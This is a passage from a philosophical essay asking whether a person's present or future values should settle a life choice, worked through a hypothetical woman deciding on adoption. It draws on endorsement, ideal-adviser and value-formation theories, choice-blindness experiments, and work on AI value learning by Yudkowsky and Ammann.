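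In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt returned to the problem by comparing a person reflecting on her desires to someone checking a sum. She could go on checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary if she is confident that she would keep getting the same answer. Similarly, a person is wholehearted about a desire when she is committed to it without reservation or remaining conflict. Wholeheartedness describes how her desires relate to one another, so it isn't another desire competing with them. But a sum has a right answer for the checking to find, and Frankfurt names nothing comparable for desires. A person may be free of conflict because she has thought hard, because she has never thought at all, or because someone has manipulated her. Frankfurt accepted a version of this in 1971, when he allowed that a willing addict might be fully responsible for taking the drug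 even if somebody else had deliberately made him an addict.

Endorsement sorts a person's desires at one time but doesn't compare one time with another, which is a difficulty for anyone whose values change. Pettigrew's Blandine could have been wholehearted about her band and later just as wholehearted about physics. Watson observes that people can disown some of their values only from the standpoint of others they keep. When Parfit's Russian nobleman gives up socialism in middle age, he judges it by the values he holds by then, just as he once used his socialist values to condemn the landowner he feared he would become.

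If Ana endorses her preference for staying childless, the endorsement account leads to the same conclusion as the view that her present values should decide. If she became a parent, she would probably endorse parenthood just as firmly.

The account helps more if Ana is divided. Suppose she grew up hearing that a child ends a woman's working life. She no longer believes it, but the thought of adopting still fills her with dread, and without the dread she would rate adoption at 7.5 instead of 4. On Watson's account the dread isn't one of her values, so her own values already favour adoption, by 7.5 to 7, and she doesn't need to consult a later self. Her true rating may instead be below 4 if she is drawn to adoption only because all her friends have children.

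### What an ideal adviser would want

People can wholeheartedly endorse something they have misunderstood, and the adviser account is meant to prevent this. Ana's ideal adviser would also know both of her possible lives, which neither of her later selves could.

Brandt gave an early version of this view in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He described a process called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant facts about what she wants, with nobody praising or blaming her. He called a desire rational if it would survive this process. For example, a man who wants to be a surgeon only because his father admired surgeons might lose the desire if he kept picturing the actual work.

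However, what a fully informed person wants for herself may be a bad guide for someone who isn't fully informed. An Ana who knew everything would have no use for a second opinion from a doctor, but the actual Ana may need one badly. Peter Railton dealt with this in *Moral Realism*, an article of 1986, by asking what the informed person would want for the uninformed one. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. The construction has four steps:

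1. Take Lonnie as he is, with his present desires and circumstances.
2. Imagine Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind, history and surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and no faults in his reasoning.
3. Ask what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to seek if he were about to find himself in Lonnie's position.
4. Find the facts about Lonnie that explain the answer. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk is hard to digest, so Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear fluids.

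Clear fluids are therefore in Lonnie's interest even though he doesn't want them. The theory is less mysterious than it sounds because, under the fourth step, Lonnie's dehydration gives him this interest, and the imaginary adviser only helps to identify it.

David Lewis combined the two accounts in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, published in 1989. Like Frankfurt, he used second-order desires, holding that to value something is to desire to desire it. For Lewis, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it when we had imagined it as fully as possible. Ana's question then becomes whether she would want to want parenthood if she could fully imagine it.

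### Whether one mind could judge every life

Lonnie's case is easy because a single fact about his body settles it. To compare whole lives, an adviser has to know what they are like to live, and David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that she may have no good way to find out. If she relies on descriptions, she is like Mary in the black-and-white room, who knows the facts about colour but has never seen it. The adviser would have to experience the lives herself.

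If the adviser lives the lives in sequence and remembers each one, her memories will distort her experience of the later ones. Sobel gives the example of an Amish life. For many Amish people, part of the experience is never having lived any other way, and an adviser who remembers a dozen other lives can't reproduce that. She could instead forget each life before she begins the next, and recover all the memories at the end. She would then have experienced each life accurately, but she would still have to compare them. We have no good reason to think that one mind could do this fairly, since each life would come with its own way of judging the others.

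Connie Rosati raised related doubts in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What someone can appreciate depends on her character, so a timid person may have to stop being timid to grasp what a bold life is like. An adviser who could appreciate every life might have so little of Ana's character left that Ana would have no reason to follow the advice. The adviser's conclusions may also depend on the order in which she learns things.

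Ana's figures show how that could happen. Suppose her adviser starts from Ana's present ratings and samples both lives, and each life moves her ratings halfway towards those of the self who would lead it. If she begins with parenthood, her rating of adoption rises from 4 to 6.5, halfway to the parent's 9. It then falls to 4.75 when she samples the childless life, because the childless Ana rates adoption at 3. The results are:

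| Order in which the adviser samples the lives | Adopting | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| Parenthood, then childlessness | 4.75 | 5.75 |
| Childlessness, then parenthood | 6.25 | 4.5 |

The adviser has the same information in both cases, but she recommends staying childless in one and adopting in the other.

A defender can reply that the adviser needs to know only Ana's two options, and may be able to hold two lives in mind even if it can't hold hundreds. This makes Sobel's problem smaller, but the order still matters. A defender might also say that Ana has a true preference only where every order gives the same result. That seems reasonable, but it would leave her without an answer in the kind of choice where she most wants advice.

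One could also object that a good adviser would be swayed less by each new experience. If each life moved her ratings by only a quarter of the distance, both orders would favour childlessness, by about 6.1 to 4.7 in one and 5.8 to 5.1 in the other. But this adviser stays close to the ratings Ana already had. We would need an independent idea of good judgement to say how far an experience ought to move her, and many people turned to the adviser account hoping to do without one.

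The starting point also matters. If we built an adviser in the same way from Ana as a parent, starting with ratings of 9 and 2, the adviser would favour adoption in either order. Railton's construction starts with the person as she is at a particular time, so we would still have to choose which Ana to start with.

Even a perfectly informed adviser might not have the right attitude to Ana. If the adviser has fully sampled parenthood, she may have come to love a particular child, and Harman's argument about love would then apply to her advice. Sobel adds that the adviser might see an ordinary, ignorant life much as we would see life with severe brain damage, and think Ana would be better off dead. A defender of the account can stipulate that the adviser cares about Ana's good, but the account was supposed to explain what Ana's good is.

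An adviser can still correct plain mistakes. If Ana wrongly thinks that adopting would force her to give up her job, she should want to be corrected, whatever values she might come to hold. The objections apply where two well-informed people could still disagree about which life was better.

### An AI system that acts on extrapolated wishes

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher writing about how to make a very powerful AI system safe, applied this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that such a system should work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", rather than simply obey their present wishes. Railton's adviser also meets the first two conditions, and the third is close to Frankfurt's second-order desires. Yudkowsky added that the system should consider how people would have developed if they had grown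 up further together, so it would have to predict how their values would change, as well as how their factual beliefs would be corrected.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should give him box B, since Fred would ask for it if he knew. Most extrapolations are less certain, and Yudkowsky names three ways they can go wrong. "Distance" is how far the predicted wish lies from anything the person would now recognise as his own. "Muddle" is conflict among the person's wishes. "Spread" is the system's uncertainty about what he would come to want, for example when small differences in how he learned something would lead him to opposite conclusions.

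Yudkowsky wanted the system to act only where people's predicted wishes are strong and clear and agree with one another. He also wanted it to need less agreement to hold back than to act.

The two orders in Ana's table are an example of spread. A system that followed Yudkowsky's proposal might correct her factual mistakes, but it wouldn't steer her towards either life. That would protect her from having someone else's guess about her true values forced on her. But it wouldn't tell her what to do, and if everyone waits, she will stay childless by default.

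The system would also have to find out what Ana wants now before it could extrapolate anything. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that choices alone don't reveal this. If Ana turns down a chance to adopt, she may want to be childless and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want a child and be systematically bad at it. Both explanations fit everything she does, and favouring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably rule out the second. To learn her wishes from her behaviour, the system needs some prior assumption about which of her choices are mistakes.

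### Preferences with the mistakes removed

Economists face the same problem. They traditionally treated people's choices as evidence of stable preferences, but experiments show that choices also depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as which dish comes first on a cafeteria counter. Many behavioural economists concluded that errors distort people's sound underlying preferences. They try to identify these errors and remove their effects, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman called preference purification. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein similarly wanted to help people choose as they would with full information, unlimited ability to reason and complete self-control.

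Ana's figures can show how such a correction works. Suppose her 4 for adoption and her 7 for childlessness came from Pettigrew's gambles, with a 40 and a 70 per cent chance of her best outcome. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a formula in 1992 by which a typical person treats a 40 per cent chance as about 37 per cent, and a 70 per cent chance as about 53. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001 that analysts should correct people's answers for such distortions. Ana's true ratings would then be about 3.7 and 5.3, and the gap between them would shrink from 3 points to 1.6. If we also correct the parent's 9 to 7.1, and give the present and later selves equal weight, adoption moves slightly ahead, by 5.41 to 5.34, whereas childlessness came out ahead in Pettigrew's weighted sum of the uncorrected figures.

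Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the whole approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that it pictures each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, removing the shell would reveal consistent preferences that don't depend on how options are presented. But psychologists haven't found such an agent, and the same mental processes produce both the choices that economists call mistakes and the ones they call correct.

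A customer may take cake when the cake comes first on the counter and fruit when the fruit comes first. Even with complete information, perfect attention and unlimited willpower, she might still find whichever comes first more appealing. If so, she hasn't overlooked any fact or made any error of logic, and better reasoning won't reveal which she really prefers. She may not really prefer either, especially if people partly construct their preferences when asked for them.

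This criticism applies less to correcting ordinary errors of fact. If the customer is allergic to nuts and takes the cake because she thinks it contains none, a friend can correct her without assuming anything about an inner agent. Ana's gambles fall between the two cases. She may treat a 70 per cent chance as 53 per cent because she is bad at handling probabilities, or because she wants to be cautious about something so important. Economists could explain the distortion to her and ask whether she wants it removed. They would then be relying on what she endorses, but she might give a different answer after becoming a parent.

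### How people judge someone else's true self

Relatives and friends often feel sure that they know what someone is really like. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested where such judgements come from. In their first study, 130 people read short descriptions of someone who had changed. Some changes were morally good, such as a neglectful father becoming devoted, some were bad, and some were neutral, such as switching to a different kind of computer. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, meaning the deepest and most essential part of the person, from a surface self learned from society or other people, or from neither. They attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones.

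The second study tested whether "good" here meant good by the participant's own standards. The researchers gave 201 people descriptions of changes, some of which would appeal more to liberals and others to conservatives. Each group tended to see the true self emerging in the changes it approved of.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans, following a plan registered in advance. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of four bad changes and 1.46 of four neutral ones. In a story about alcoholism, about 65 per cent of those who read about a change for the better chose the true self, compared with 35 per cent of those who read about a change for the worse. But in a story about a boss, more people chose the true self for the bad change than for the good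 one.

The political results were clearer. Lee and Feldman asked 414 liberals and 218 conservatives how far each change came from something that had always been deep within the person. The average answers, on a nine-point scale, were:

| Kind of change | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Towards liberal values, such as from sexist to egalitarian | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Towards conservative values, such as from atheist to religious | 4.89 | 6.63 |

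The original study found only a small effect of politics. The effect's partial eta squared, which is the share of variation it accounts for once the other effects in the analysis are set aside, was 0.04, compared with 0.35 in the replication. The general advantage of good changes over bad and neutral ones fell from 0.39 in the original to 0.20 in the replication, which is still large.

Another experiment by Newman and colleagues tests the endorsement account more directly. It uses the case of a man who is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more inclined to see his true self in the attraction, while conservatives were more inclined to see it in the belief. On Watson's account, the man's considered belief about how to live should count as his own value, whatever an observer thinks of it. Lee and Feldman didn't repeat this experiment, partly because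 American attitudes to religion are changing quickly.

These biases can also affect judgements that aren't explicitly about a true self. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argue from five experiments that beliefs about a good true self influence people's judgements of what someone values, whether he is happy and whether he has been weak-willed. A daughter who reports what her father has always valued may therefore be partly reporting her own values.

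### Relatives of people with dementia

Those experiments used invented characters. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, studied real changes by questioning 248 people who had a relative with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral conduct, for example by making a person callous or dishonest. Alzheimer's disease is best known for damaging memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement, so it served as a comparison. Participants listed the patient's symptoms and answered questions such as whether he ever seemed like a stranger.

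Strohminger told The New Republic, in *Would You Rather Lose Your Morals or Your Memory?*, that relatives thought patients with ALS had changed least, those with frontotemporal dementia most, and those with Alzheimer's somewhere in between. Because the symptoms of these diseases overlap, Strohminger and Nichols also used a statistical model to estimate how much each kind of symptom contributed to the change relatives saw. Damage to moral traits had by far the largest effect, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

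The study relied on relatives' reports, and the same relatives described both the symptoms and the change in identity. A wife who already felt that her husband had become a stranger might have been more likely to describe him as unkind. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, replicated an earlier experiment by Strohminger and Nichols, in which people imagined changes in someone's traits and judged that moral changes would alter him most. That supports the general finding but doesn't replicate the dementia study.

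The moral changes in dementia were also mostly for the worse. Heiphetz (2018) describes an experiment by Kevin Tobia in which people thought a fictional character's identity had changed more when he became crueller than when he became kinder. If a disease made a harsh man gentle, his family might say his true self had come out. So the dementia results may partly reflect the same belief in a good true self, rather than a neutral judgement that moral traits make people who they are.

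### What this does to claims about true values

These experiments show that people's judgements about true selves are poor evidence of someone's true values. A man who becomes religious either has or hasn't acted on something deep in himself, yet liberals and conservatives who read the same facts about him give different answers. Ana's mother, who wants a grandchild, would probably see the real Ana in a decision to adopt, and a friend who values independence would probably see her in a decision not to, so neither opinion should count for much as evidence of Ana's true values.

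Ana may have the same bias about herself. A person who approves of how she has changed could easily mistake her approval for self-discovery. Whichever choice Ana made, she might later say that she had learned from it who she really was. In most of these experiments, though, participants answered questions about other people, so the results don't establish that people have this bias about themselves.

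It doesn't follow that nobody has true values. If people tended to call any food they liked healthy, their opinions about health would be unreliable, but some foods would still be healthier than others. Strohminger, quoted in the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *'True self' Journal Club*, calls the true self "a hopeful phantasm". That may be true of the hidden, always good self that most people imagine, but it doesn't refute Frankfurt, Watson or Railton, because none of them claims that true values must be good. Whatever observers think, Frankfurt's willing addict endorses his craving, and Lonnie would be better off with clear fluids.

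The experiments do affect how people can use these theories. A doctor or relative who has to judge what a patient would endorse, or what an ideal adviser would want for him, will usually have incomplete evidence and may fill the gaps with her own values. She can reduce this risk by relying on what the patient said or did before the question arose, and by asking whether someone with different values would read that evidence the same way.

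## The view that what matters is how the change came about

Suppose two women have both come to love a strict religious life. One read about it for years, argued with friends who disagreed, and spent a summer with a community before she joined. The other joined a group that kept her short of sleep, cut her off from her family and punished her for asking questions. They now want the same things and are equally sure of them, but most people would trust the first woman's values more, because she could notice, question and resist what was happening to her and the second woman could not. This judgement doesn't require believing that either woman has true values beneath the ones she holds.

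This view is most attractive if people often have no fixed values to discover. Psychologists have found some support for this in experiments where people seem to work out what they prefer only when asked, and their answers depend on the form of the question.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. One pair looked like this:

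| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

A student with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet he chose. But 127 of the students priced the long shot higher every time they chose a safer bet. Choosing the long shot and pricing the safer bet higher was rare, and 144 students never did it. Most students hadn't thought of their choices as toss-ups, since 65 per cent never described a preference as "slight".

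Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, so the $16 prize raises the price they set. They have no such starting point when they choose between bets.

Real money reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment, 14 students made each choice three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the final one, and then played the bets. When they chose the safer bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the opposite reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safer bet all three times but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with his answers. *Response-Induced Reversals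 of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports a repeat of the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people, seven of them dealers, played with their own money. When they chose the safer of two favourable bets, they priced the long shot higher 81 per cent of the time.

There may be no fact about which bet such a player really prefers. The same could be true of Ana if her ratings came from Pettigrew's gambles and another kind of question would have reversed them. But the bets in each pair were worth about the same on average, so the players had little reason to favour either. Few people would change their ranking of $16 and $4 because someone asked differently. The experiments are therefore better evidence about close or unfamiliar choices than about everything a person cares about.

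### People who defend answers they didn't give

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly switch a person's answer and ask her to explain it. In the first experiment, participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the other photograph. They missed 87 per cent of the switches at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*.

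Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did something similar with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some statements were general principles and others concerned current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale. The researchers then used a slip of paper to secretly turn two of the statements into their opposites, so someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. Participants then read some of their answers aloud and explained them. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice the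 reversals. Even when participants had answered 1 or 9, they missed about a third of them.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues surveyed people during the 2010 Swedish election campaign and altered enough of each person's answers to make that person appear to favour the opposing coalition. Participants corrected only 22 per cent of the altered answers they had to explain. By the end, 10 per cent had switched coalitions and another 19 per cent had gone from a definite preference to undecided.

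The effect on voting did not appear in Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar test before the 2015 presidential election. The 56 people tested in person missed 60 per cent of the altered answers, but nobody who had a candidate abandoned him. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, about 5 per cent of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 4 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The online participants were less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they left the altered ones uncorrected, so some trace of the original opinion may have survived.

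Most of these experiments ended within minutes. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that switching faces changed people's preferences straight afterwards, but the effect was gone a week later. Changes in political opinions lasted longer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, altered two answers for each of 140 people and didn't tell them until a week later. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. When they rated those issues again a few minutes later, 73 per cent of their ratings had crossed to the other side of the scale. After a week, 41 per cent were still on that side, compared with 10 to 12 per cent for answers that participants had corrected or that nobody had altered. The shift was larger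 among people who had to give reasons for the false answer. A second experiment with 232 people confirmed the main results.

These are mostly opinions about policy, and a person can change her mind about surveillance while valuing privacy and safety as much as before. They are still a useful test case. A participant might oppose national control of schools, accept a false answer in favour of it, and still favour it a week later. She can defend this opinion and feels no conflict about it, so on the endorsement account it seems to be hers. But she holds it because a computer program moved a mark across a screen. If she found that out, she would have good reason to reconsider the opinion, even if she then kept it.

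The experiments also rule out the simplest version of the view, which is that a value has authority only if nothing outside the person influenced it. If the wording of a question can change what people prefer, hardly any preference would meet that condition. A workable version has to distinguish acceptable influences from unacceptable ones.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He changes his belief about how they taste, but people can also stop wanting something just because they can't have it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster asks why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants have already shrunk to fit what is available.

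Elster contrasts this kind of adaptation with character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her own desires, as the Stoics advised. Both spare her the frustration of wanting what she can't have. But adaptation happens without her noticing, and it usually works by making the unavailable option seem worse. Someone who plans her character is more likely to try to value what she has more highly. A runner who injures her knee might adapt by coming to believe that running was always boring, or she might set out to learn to love swimming.

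Elster also separates adaptation from learning. If someone moves from a village to a city and stops liking village life only because she can no longer have it, her old preference should return when she moves back. If she has learned something about the two ways of life, it may not. He adds that if a person was free to act otherwise, we have better evidence that her preference isn't adaptive. If the fox could reach the grapes and still left them alone, we would have more reason to believe he didn't want them.

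But not all unplanned adaptation is objectionable. A man who loses his sight may gradually come to care less about painting and more about music. He doesn't plan this and might not notice it, but if someone described the change to him, he might have no objection to how it came about.

### Christman's test and Mele's implanted values

The philosopher John Christman makes that reaction the test. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he holds that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her ability to reflect on it must also have been unimpaired, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asks instead whether she would feel alienated from the value if she reflected on how she came to have it. The blind man passes this test. The participant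 in the schools experiment might keep her new opinion but would probably reject how she acquired it.

An example from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) shows why someone might want a stricter test. Ann and Beth are equally gifted philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth has other interests and works less. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values and remove the ones that compete with them. Beth wakes up as devoted to philosophy as Ann, and when she reflects on her new values, she wholeheartedly endorses them. We couldn't tell the two women apart by looking only at what they now want and how they reflect on it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in living by these values and Beth isn't, and that the difference must lie in their histories.

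Mele objects to the process because it bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values she can't practically shed, and because she didn't arrange it herself. Someone who takes an antidepressant may come to care about her friends again through a change in her brain chemistry, without weighing any reasons to do so. But if she chose the treatment knowing what it might do, her own judgement played a part. Mele's condition requires only the absence of this kind of bypassing, not any particular history, so it doesn't imply that people must have chosen all their values.

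### Ammann's two-sided problem

Nora Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, applies this view to AI systems. She argues that human values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. She concludes that people who build such systems have to avoid both causing illegitimate change and preventing legitimate change.

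Ammann uses "legitimate" to describe the process by which values change, much as a government can be legitimate because it won a fair election, whatever one thinks of its policies. She proposes judging a change by how far the person directed it and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. If someone suspects he is missing something in jazz and goes to concerts until he loves it, much like Callard's Bill, the change does well on both counts. A change does badly if a cult used drugs and psychological pressure to make someone love jazz. Ammann finds a third case harder to classify. A recommender system, the software that selects what a user sees, keeps showing someone videos about jazz until he becomes obsessed. He could have stopped watching, but he hadn't been looking for a new interest, and the company may have designed the system to hold his attention. She offers this account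 only as a starting point.

A system can also prevent change by treating the values it has on record as complete, and this problem is easier to overlook. Ammann draws on what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse, in which an explicit measure of something people care about narrows what they pay attention to. If a school judges its success only by average grades, its teachers and pupils may gradually stop noticing curiosity, and then they won't notice that they are losing it. An AI system that screens job applications could have a similar effect by rejecting an unusual candidate who might have led a human recruiter to realise that the firm was looking for the wrong qualities. An assistant that suggests hobbies to fit a user's existing tastes could keep him from finding new ones.

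Ammann thinks preventing such changes can wrong people because it takes away some of their freedom to determine their own lives. She also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and so need room to change their minds.

A designer could reduce the risk of manipulation by training a system never to shift what its users want, but this might also stop it from introducing them to anything unfamiliar. Even a system that shows people only what they already like affects what they become. Ammann's distinction is useful only if designers can tell the two kinds of change apart. Researchers would also need to measure how much present systems change anyone's values.

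### Objections

One objection to Christman's test is that people have to judge the process by standards it may have given them. Beth would have resisted the brainwashing if we had described it to her beforehand. Afterwards she might be grateful for it, since it gave her the work she now loves, and she might then pass the test. Mele's condition avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on her verdict.

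We can also test the method apart from its result by asking Beth whether she would accept it if another dean had used it to make her lazy. If not, she can't defend it just by saying that she likes how she turned out. This test won't work with everyone, since a man who grew up believing that people should take their values from authority might approve of any result that authority produced. Outsiders aren't neutral either. If they judge methods as they judge true selves, they will tend to see reflection in conversions they like and brainwashing in those they don't. But people can still discover mistakes without first setting aside everything they believe, just as they can when they check one memory against others. Someone can find out, for example, that a mentor lied to her.

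A four-year-old can't consent to the values her parents teach her, and by the time she can evaluate those values, they have already shaped how she judges them. If that made them illegitimate, nobody would have any legitimate values. Mele can say that teaching a small child doesn't bypass her capacity for self-control, because she has little of it, but the same would be true if her parents taught her to hate their neighbours.

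A better reply is to consider what the upbringing leaves the child able to do later. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off choices a child will be entitled to make when she grows up. Parents can teach honesty or a religion and still answer her questions, let her meet people who live differently and accept that she may leave. This limits how they pass on their values without requiring them to have none. It can't make every upbringing equally open, since someone who grows up speaking one language or living on a farm will always find some lives easier to imagine than others.

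A fair process can also produce terrible values. In another of Mele's examples, Chuck once felt guilty about his cruelty and deliberately trained himself out of the guilt, until he could enjoy killing people wholeheartedly. Because he chose this change, he passes Elster's test for character planning. Mele contrasts him with Sally, one of the kindest people in the world, whom brainwashers turn overnight into someone with values like Chuck's. If Sally kills someone the next day, we would probably blame her much less than Chuck, but the harm to the victim would be the same.

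The best reply is that a fair process can make values a person's own and give her some claim to run her life by them, but it can't make them good or entitle her to impose them on anyone else. The vegetarian who expects to eat meat at 50 might change her mind after years of careful argument or simply because eating meat is convenient. We might respect the first change more, but the animals would suffer equally in both cases. Similarly, an unfair process doesn't make the resulting values bad. If someone secretly made a murderer kind overnight, the murderer would have reason to complain about the method, but nobody should want his old values back.

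### What one would have to know about Ana

On this view, we can't decide what Ana should do from her ratings alone, because they don't show how she came to hold them. Suppose that at 28 she had rated adoption at 8 and childlessness at 7, and an agency then told her she would never be allowed to adopt. If she now rates adoption at 4 for that reason, she has done what the fox did. Her old rating might return if the agency changed its rules. But if the rating fell because she spent a year helping a friend with an adopted child, she may have learned something about what suits her.

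The values she would have as a parent need the same scrutiny. Her rating of childlessness would fall from 7 to 2 just when it stopped being available, which is the pattern Elster warns about. Even if we put that rating back at 7, she would still prefer adoption, at 9, so the reason her rating of adoption would rise matters more. It might rise because she got to know a child and came to love the child. Hardly anyone plans each step of that, but few parents would object to it on reflection. It might instead rise because she was exhausted and cut off from her friends, and her family shamed her whenever she said she missed her old life.

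Adoption is also very hard to undo, which matters if a change is legitimate only when the person can stop it. But a patient can't stop an operation halfway through, and her consent still counts if she understood this beforehand. Ana can consent to adoption in the same way, as long as she remains free afterwards to question how she has changed and to say so if she regrets it.

Assuming that her values would stay much as they are if she didn't adopt, there are four possibilities:

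| How her present values formed | How her values as a parent would form | What this view implies |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly | Fairly | Both have authority, so she still has to weigh them |
| Fairly | Unfairly | She should stay childless |
| Unfairly | Fairly | Her later values favour adopting, but she should re-examine her present ones first |
| Unfairly | Unfairly | Neither set can settle the choice |

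The first row may well describe most people in her position, and in that case the view alone doesn't lead to a verdict. But unlike the other views, it suggests steps she could take to influence how she would change. Before adopting, she could arrange regular time away from the child, keep up her work and friendships, and ask someone she trusts to listen without judging her if she has doubts. If she then came to rate parenthood at 9, she would have more reason to trust that rating.

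## What a change of moral outlook says about one's present moral beliefs

Suppose a vegetarian ate meat happily as a teenager and expects to do so again at 50. She thinks she learned something at 20 that she will later lose sight of. At 50 she will probably think vegetarianism was a phase she grew out of. She can't tell which account is right from how confident she feels, because she will have been confident each time.

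People who think later values can be better informed expect some moral changes to come from learning. Parfit's Russian nobleman, by contrast, expected wealth to corrupt him. Other apparent changes may be only noise, as most of the one-year change in the Dutch panel probably was. The vegetarian has to decide which of these her own changes resemble, and how confident she can therefore be in her present moral beliefs.

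### Cohen's twins

The philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist family in Montreal and remained an uncompromising egalitarian. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he imagines identical twins who are separated at birth and meet at twenty, one a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic, each because of their upbringing. Each has already heard the other's arguments and knows how to answer them. Then each realises that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to keep their convictions. He admits that his own would be shaken if he met a twin who had been raised in a middle-of-the-road home and tolerated some inequality, even if the twin had no new argument. He has no such twin, but imagining one raises the same doubt.

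Cohen turns the story into an argument:

1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than a rival if you know you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival.
3. Many people can see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing, and that their grounds for it are no better than other people's grounds for a rival belief.
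4. So their beliefs are irrational.

Cohen isn't sure the argument is sound, but he can't easily find the fault in it, and most people don't regard such beliefs as irrational. The argument doesn't undermine everything we learn as children, because someone who grew up believing that the earth is round can point to overwhelming evidence for it. A communist might claim to know a deeper case for communism than its critics have heard. Cohen answers that the critics probably know an equally deep case for their own views.

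The problem also arises outside religion and politics. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because Europe sounded more exciting. At Oxford he learned to separate analytic truths, which are true solely because of what their words mean, from synthetic ones, which also depend on how the world is. Philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard mostly reject this distinction. Cohen worked hard on the arguments against it and found them weak, but he suspects he would have found them strong if he had gone to Harvard.

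Someone who has changed her mind disagrees with her earlier self much as Cohen's twins disagree with each other, except that she has held both views. If she changed because she found something out, her earlier self lacked her present grounds, and the second premise doesn't count against her. If the only difference is that she has a new set of friends, she is in the same position as the twins. She may find it hard to tell which has happened, since people often forget how convincing an abandoned view once seemed.

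### When an influence is a reason for doubt

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, doubts that the origin of a belief creates a separate problem. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, reports his argument that the worry comes from other sources, chiefly disagreement. On this view, Cohen has reason for concern because intelligent, well-informed people at Harvard reject what he believes. White also considers a case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it did have would reject his belief. White grants that this should trouble Cohen, but argues that the worry is still about disagreement.

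Vavova thinks the worry is about error, and that disagreement is only one sign of it. People could agree because they all share the same bias. She imagines an experiment in which you watch a video and then read data about whether pets help chronically ill patients. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the researchers write to say that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data. They can't tell you which group you were in.

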